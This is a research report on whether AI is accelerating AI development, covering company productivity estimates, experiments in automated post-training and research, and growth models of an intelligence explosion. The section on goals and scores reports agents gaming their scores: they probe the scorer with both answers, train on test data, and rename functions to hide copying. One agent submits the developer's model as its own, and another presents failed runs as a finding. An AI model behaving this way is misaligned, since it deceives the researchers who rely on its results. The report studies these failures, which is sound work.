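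A newer trial would show how large this error is now, but METR has not been able to run one because, as Kwa explains, too many developers refused to do some of their tasks without AI. METR instead surveyed engineers and researchers, who reported that AI roughly doubled their output. The refusals suggest that developers find AI very useful, but they don't show how much faster it makes the work. The developers' own estimates may not be reliable either, since those in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would be a bit under threefold, close to Kwa's figure. The agreement may well be a coincidence, because the error may have changed in size since 2025.

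METR (2026) also examined an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, which the company had used in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers.

Anthropic's other statements don't fit well with a fourfold gain either. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would double the overall pace of AI progress. A fourfold gain in March should then have brought Anthropic close to a doubling, but in April the company described itself as "well short" of one. The staff may have overestimated their gain, or faster staff may matter less to overall progress than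 Redwood Research supposes.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has since examined Anthropic's internal records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

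METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not a share of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI assistance would account for about 0.8 of the increase, and other changes at the company would account for the rest.

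The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. It also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI tends to do best.

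Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information before publication, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. This is better than relying on the company alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the broader complaint that information about AI research automation comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

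OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in making AI look productive. But Anthropic also has a reason to understate AI's contribution, because a doubling of the pace of progress is one of the thresholds in its own safety policy. Its public risk report of August 2026 called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already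 crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. So the public wording, if anything, understated how much AI was contributing.

### Tests on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do some of its own work without help. Its staff gave them tasks they regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six recent models scored 100% on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

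A model can score 65% without having done about two thirds of the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covers an October round of the tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch AI would reject the work or send it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A person who knew the subject would probably catch this quickly, but in a development process without people, the false finding could shape the next experiment.

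In the November tests, the models showed similar weaknesses in research. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 76% success rate, since that figure depends on a Claude model's judgment of other Claude models. This is less of a problem for the test of next steps, where the judge usually preferred the researcher's choice when that choice had been strong.

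These results are compatible with the companies' figures, because a model whose work always needs correction can still save an engineer many hours. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measure work that people direct and correct, which rates at most a 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Full self-building would need a 5. Epoch AI studies and writes about AI but does not train leading models, so its tests are better evidence about research judgment in general than about the particular skills of building AI.

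The scores are also rising. In October the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks. Epoch AI has already removed basic chart-making from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

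## What have experiments shown when AI systems were set to improve AI?

In experiments, AI systems have improved the software around a model, made training slightly cheaper, post-trained small models and carried out research projects with very little help. People chose the goal and how to score the results, and the model doing the work usually stayed the same throughout. These jobs are much smaller than building a leading model. But the experiments have an advantage over companies' figures about their own staff, because the researchers know what the AI started with, what it could change and how far it got.

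### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how a Gödel machine would prove that a change to its own code is beneficial before making it:

1. The program starts with some method for its ordinary tasks and a second routine that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the value of each outcome.
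2. The search routine generates possible rewrites. With each one it tries to prove that switching now would bring a better expected result than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds a valid proof, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the search routine.

The program keeps searching for rewrites while it leaves its code alone, so it accepts one only if switching now beats waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber proves that each change is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

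The need for proof also makes the design impractical. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some real improvements. A realistic machine would also have to ignore any improvement it couldn't prove within its limited time and memory, and for today's AI that means nearly all of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that adding a tool for running tests may help a programming agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen, but it is easy to add the tool and check whether the agent improves.

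The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, replacing the proof with a test:

1. The researchers start an archive with one simple programming agent. It consists of a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The result is a new agent.
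4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system then returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The first agent had solved 20%. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and begun making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Keeping the weaker agents also helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

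A search that keeps the best of 80 agents will favour some that were merely lucky on the test tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks the search used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, but most of the improvement seems real. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model.

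Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly. This is good evidence that the evolved agents were better at improving agents, which RSI in the strict sense requires. But the model itself and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same. The researchers left retraining the model to future work because of its cost and complexity.

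Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants, and that Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure that makes the changes.

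### Making training cheaper

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a similar loop to improve other programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores each new version (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Gemini models then read some earlier versions with their scores and propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each edited program, starting with quick tests to reject bad versions before running slower ones. It stores promising versions in a database, and the next proposals build on them.

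One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a *kernel* (a small, heavily used program) that multiplies large tables of numbers when Google trains Gemini. The chip has to split the tables into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the tables, the chip's memory and many other factors. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve looked for better rules using half of a set of real cases, and the researchers tested the result on the other half. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

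These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding new targets to make further progress. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

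AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini made its own training more efficient. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loop takes months. The 1% saving is very small next to the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate. AlphaEvolve did better with a mixture of large and small models than with a small one alone, so a better Gemini should find larger savings. That could strengthen the loop, but each round has to wait for Google to train a better Gemini.

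Anthropic's training-code test produced much larger numbers. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

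Anthropic warns that this does not mean it can train its models 52 times faster. The multiple depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. Removing the waste could make a program up to 50 times faster if it used 2% of a chip's capacity, but only 1.25 times faster if it already used 80%. Engineers at AI companies have already removed much of the waste from the code they actually train with, so a 23% gain on one expert-written kernel is a good result. The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. In eleven months, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it.

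### Training a model from start to finish

Faster code saves compute, but a better successor also needs better training. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do post-training by themselves. They gave each agent a small model that had only been pre-trained, a benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agent received no training data or starting code, so it had to find or make the data, write the training program and submit a trained model. Each agent faced all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

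In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. The model solved none of the problems in a quick test at the start. Claude collected about 200,000 examples, but its first attempt at training timed out after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 29% of the test problems. It used its remaining time to raise this to 37%. The run cost $4.62, not including the chip.

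The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the combinations, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. The untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers included a few worked examples in the prompt, so much of what the agents taught was probably how to follow instructions and format an answer. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching these skills, but think that matching the developers will take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning. Nearly all the agents trained the models to imitate good answers.

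The agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, the agent only had to improve this one skill, while Google was trying to make a model that is good at many things.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the developer's version scored 44.8%. The agent closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed about 36% of the gap across all four models, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were also uneven across tasks. Its version beat the developer's on function calling, 93.5% to 84%, but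 scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against the developer's 49.2%.

Some of the progress on this benchmark has come from organising the agents' work better. One system keeps a branching record of its attempts at preparing data and reuses what it learned. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers generate many post-training tasks, record agents working on them, and use the records to train a model that is better at post-training. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, this approach would change the model that does the improving.

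### Whole research projects

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March 2026, presented an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that AI can produce work that looks acceptable to experts. It is weaker evidence that AI can advance the field, because workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference and reviewers rarely rerun the experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the system as an early demonstration. They add that today's systems still sometimes misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

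Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) had a more exact measure of success. It studied how a strong student can learn from a teacher who makes many mistakes, a problem people will face if they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a weak model and the student was a stronger one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

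The floor was the weak teacher's own accuracy. The ceiling was the accuracy that the strong model reached when it trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

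Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments, and shared results and code with the others. One of their methods kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best fitted the patterns already present inside the strong model. It recovered 75%, and the researchers thought people might not have come up with it.

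The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they worked many more hours than two people could in a week and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The people also tuned known methods instead of trying to invent new ones. Even so, the agents recovered far more of the gap, at a modest cost.

Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, and the final result was worse. But requiring a fixed sequence of steps seemed to hurt the results, because it kept the agents from running a quick test before a full experiment. Wen and colleagues suggest that research judgment may matter less than trying a wide variety of ideas. That may be true when each idea can be scored within hours, but much of the variety in this experiment came from people.

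The methods only partly carried over to new settings. The best one worked on separate mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak and that a better way of questioning it might help. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

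A follow-up in August had more success with larger models. Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery, one at a time. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen benchmarks, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's own process had closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

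This is probably the closest of these experiments to an AI building its successor, because a weaker model did part of a stronger model's post-training. But it covered only behaviour for which benchmarks exist, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Goals and scores set by people

Several of these experiments were closed loops, but they were bounded because the AI did not decide what counted as better. Their weak point was the score, which agents repeatedly found ways to raise without doing the work.

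In the weak-to-strong project, agents picked a test question they were unsure about, submitted both possible answers in turn and kept the one that raised the score. None of the researchers had predicted this or the other tricks the agents found. The best method also worked on new data, which suggests that it was more than a trick. In the August follow-up, a Claude monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%, though it may have missed some.

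In PostTrainBench, an AI judge raised 12 flags over 84 runs by Opus 4.6, mostly for training on test questions or material derived from them. In one case the agent renamed functions, which disguised the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted the developer's version as its own. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so cheating that the judge caught didn't raise the averages.

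Rank and colleagues note that the best agent broke the rules most often, and argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results support this only weakly, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.6% and the judge found no violations in any of its runs.

If agents can carry out most of a project that has a good scoring method, people's work shifts towards designing the scores. Wen and colleagues expect score design to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. This bottleneck may be hard to remove, since they tried to make their tests resistant to cheating and the agents still found ways around the fixes.

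### Did the gains continue?

Within a single experiment, the gains often slowed or reached a limit. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for the full ten. Giving the agents twenty hours didn't help, because they often stopped before the tenth hour. The weak-to-strong agents had almost nothing left to gain after recovering 97% of the gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents late in its 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer run would continue to help.

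Newer models have continued to score higher. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, with about half a year between the first release and the last. The training-code results rose even faster. These gains came from new models that Anthropic built with people directing the work, not from the loops in the experiments.

None of the experiments ran for several model generations, so none could meet the test in *From Grind to Grasp* that each successor must make the next advance easier. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was a single step in one part of post-training, and Opus 4.8 did not then train a model of its own.

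## When does the feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

The loop speeds up if better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find, and fades otherwise. Researchers study it with a growth model that economists developed for technology in general. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, but nobody knows the value of its most important parameter well.

### The growth model

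The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality (how good the algorithms, data and methods are), and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how fast and how well they work. The model does not include limits from compute or data.

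The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much more labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some duplicate work or wait for other people's results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the group adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

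Once AI systems do all of AI research, better software supplies the extra research labour, whereas in farming the extra researchers have to come from elsewhere because a better crop doesn't produce new crop scientists. Suppose first that software improvements only reduce the compute needed to run AI. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many, so E doubles when A doubles.

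Now suppose that the improvements only reduce the compute needed for training. The company can use the same chips to train a more capable AI, so it has the same number of AI researchers, but each one achieves more. E still doubles with A if this gain in ability has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues make this assumption but admit it may be questionable.

In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E, and writing c for k^λ, gives:

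dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, or the percentage improvement per unit of time:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. When r is above 1, a fully automated loop speeds up because the growth rate rises as the software improves. When r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but the growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

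### Two worked examples

For their main example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The growth rate depends on A^(λ−β), and λ − β is 0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. The second takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6.
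3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times.
4. Nine doublings, which is slightly more than necessary, take about 17 months in total.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The same nine doublings take more than six years.

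| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |
| Pace afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times | the same | 0.3 times |

Even the loop that fades makes the software 512 times better in the end. In its first year, it would be hard to distinguish from the loop with r = 1, because the first few doublings take almost the same time in both.

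The timing in the first example depends on λ as well as r. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which seems optimistic. If λ were 1 and β were lower in proportion, r would still be 1.39, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

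The example also starts at today's pace, although full automation could suddenly increase the labour available. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens over the length of a person's working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second, allow for a tenfold error either way, and get the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's AI models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the model, taken literally, would predict an enormous leap on the first day. The example sensibly leaves this out because nobody has tested the model on a jump like that.

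### Estimates of r

The values of λ and β in the first example are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a study for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the growth in each field's software efficiency with the growth in its number of published papers, which they used as a proxy for research labour. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors.) Roughly, r is 2 if efficiency doubles twice in the time labour takes to double once.

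The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. For language models, Ho and Whitfill give a 90% probability that r lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which the loop would fade.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which measures research effort directly at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that compute there grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which gives growth in total research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, slightly less than research effort, so r is about 0.96. That is just below the threshold, whereas the estimate for language models based on paper counts is well above it.

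Several problems affect these numbers, and they don't all push in the same direction.

A count of papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that helped language models. For example, the Transformer uses a technique that owes much to computer vision. The OpenAI figures also leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have. If so, including them would lower the measured growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

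**Growing compute.** Companies' compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, and some improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. The Transformer, for example, brings fairly small gains at low compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on larger computers. If compute stopped growing, r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

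In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the case for acceleration, but only slightly. Davidson thinks that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. This gives more reason to trust the companies' internal figures than the published estimates of r, which rely on trends over many years.

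The same issue affects METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

**The estimates of r measure training efficiency, not ability.** The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much compute the models need to run, and nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running. Ability is even harder to include. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. If a more intelligent AI can do research that no number of weaker ones could, the real r may be higher. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency,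 it may have grown much more slowly, which would make r lower. The estimates also mostly leave out progress in post-training, which probably makes them too low.

The choice of scale for A matters too. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale, so the same progress looks exponential on a graph of the odds of beating a fixed opponent. AI research has no agreed scale for intelligence, so the same progress could look steady on one graph and accelerating on another.

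Economists have tested the model only on economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research labour might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough labour it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which extra labour helps only up to a point that depends on the current state of the software, but this version is harder to estimate from data.

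The estimates could also fall by a factor of three, to below 1, if research depends on compute for experiments as much as Ho and Whitfill's simplest calculation assumes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this assumption with data from four companies, but their two versions of the model gave conflicting answers.

The evidence makes an r above 1 plausible but doesn't establish it. Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of the existing data would add little. They would prefer experiments, such as measuring how much software progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms.

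### How fast software is improving

The length of the first doubling comes from measurements of software progress, which vary widely. Most report the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year.

A widely used 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others is threefold a year for pre-training, or a doubling every 7.6 months. The 4.5-month doubling time in the worked example comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and corresponds to roughly sixfold a year. This study puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates for the whole development process, a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 2026 estimate of tenfold.

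The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. A reader objected that the result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Inefficient models are easy to improve on, and the objection seems right for the growth model, in which A describes the best software available.

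The cost of running models has fallen even faster in some cases. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware got cheaper. If the cost of running automated researchers falls this fast, their number could grow very quickly, even if training improves slowly.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. The article includes a graph of Anthropic's *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It can't capture progress in reinforcement learning, which is one reason estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining tend to be lower than estimates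 for the whole training process.

The timetable depends heavily on how fast software improves. With the λ and β of the first worked example, software that improved threefold a year would reach the tenfold pace after about 29 months, compared with about 14 months for software that improved tenfold a year.

The disagreement about how fast software is improving also affects estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill's second method divides the growth in software efficiency by the growth in research effort, and it uses the estimate of threefold growth in efficiency a year. If efficiency at OpenAI had really grown sixfold a year with the same effort, r would be about 1.6 instead of 0.96. The loop speeds up only if r is above 1, so whether we should expect it to speed up depends partly on which growth rate is right.

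### How long each round takes

In the first worked example, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 19 months, at which point software quality would be infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and it appears in the growth model whenever r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it to happen. For growth to even come close, he says, the rounds of the loop would have to become extremely short.

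(Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, and they are equal when β is 1, so they are easy to confuse. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, however, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Here r always means the ratio.)

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before the model can do any research. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. If it never falls below one week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so software quality is still finite at the end of the year.

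Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold:

- **The rounds shrink fast enough.** The lengths of all the rounds, added together, must come to a finite total.
- **The gains don't run out.** The improvements, added together, must grow without limit.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop in 1985 that meets both. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 years.

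Software quality can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the rounds took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their length would approach zero, but the total would grow past any limit. Only finitely many rounds would be complete by any given date, so software quality would still be finite then, even if each round brought an enormous gain. If the rounds shrink slightly faster than this, even small and diminishing gains can add up to infinity in a finite time.

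Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months to develop, and a new way of making chips can take decades. A long training run can take three months or more. In the first worked example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so a company with three-month training runs would need each new model to provide roughly six doublings at once. Companies might avoid some of the delay by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, or by making training faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

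Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through phases:

1. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially, at a steady percentage rate.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate.
4. AI capabilities approach some upper limit, and growth slows down.

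The growth rate rises only in the second phase, assuming that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. Ord considers this assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

The phases also make an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points every month, it would never become infinite, even though the first three months look like the start of a singularity. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how the loop will behave later.

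The feedback loop could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### How strong the loop is now

So far, r has described a loop in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including METR staff, ask whether today's partly automated loop is already strong enough to keep speeding up by itself. They call acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue even after the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

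Their test multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

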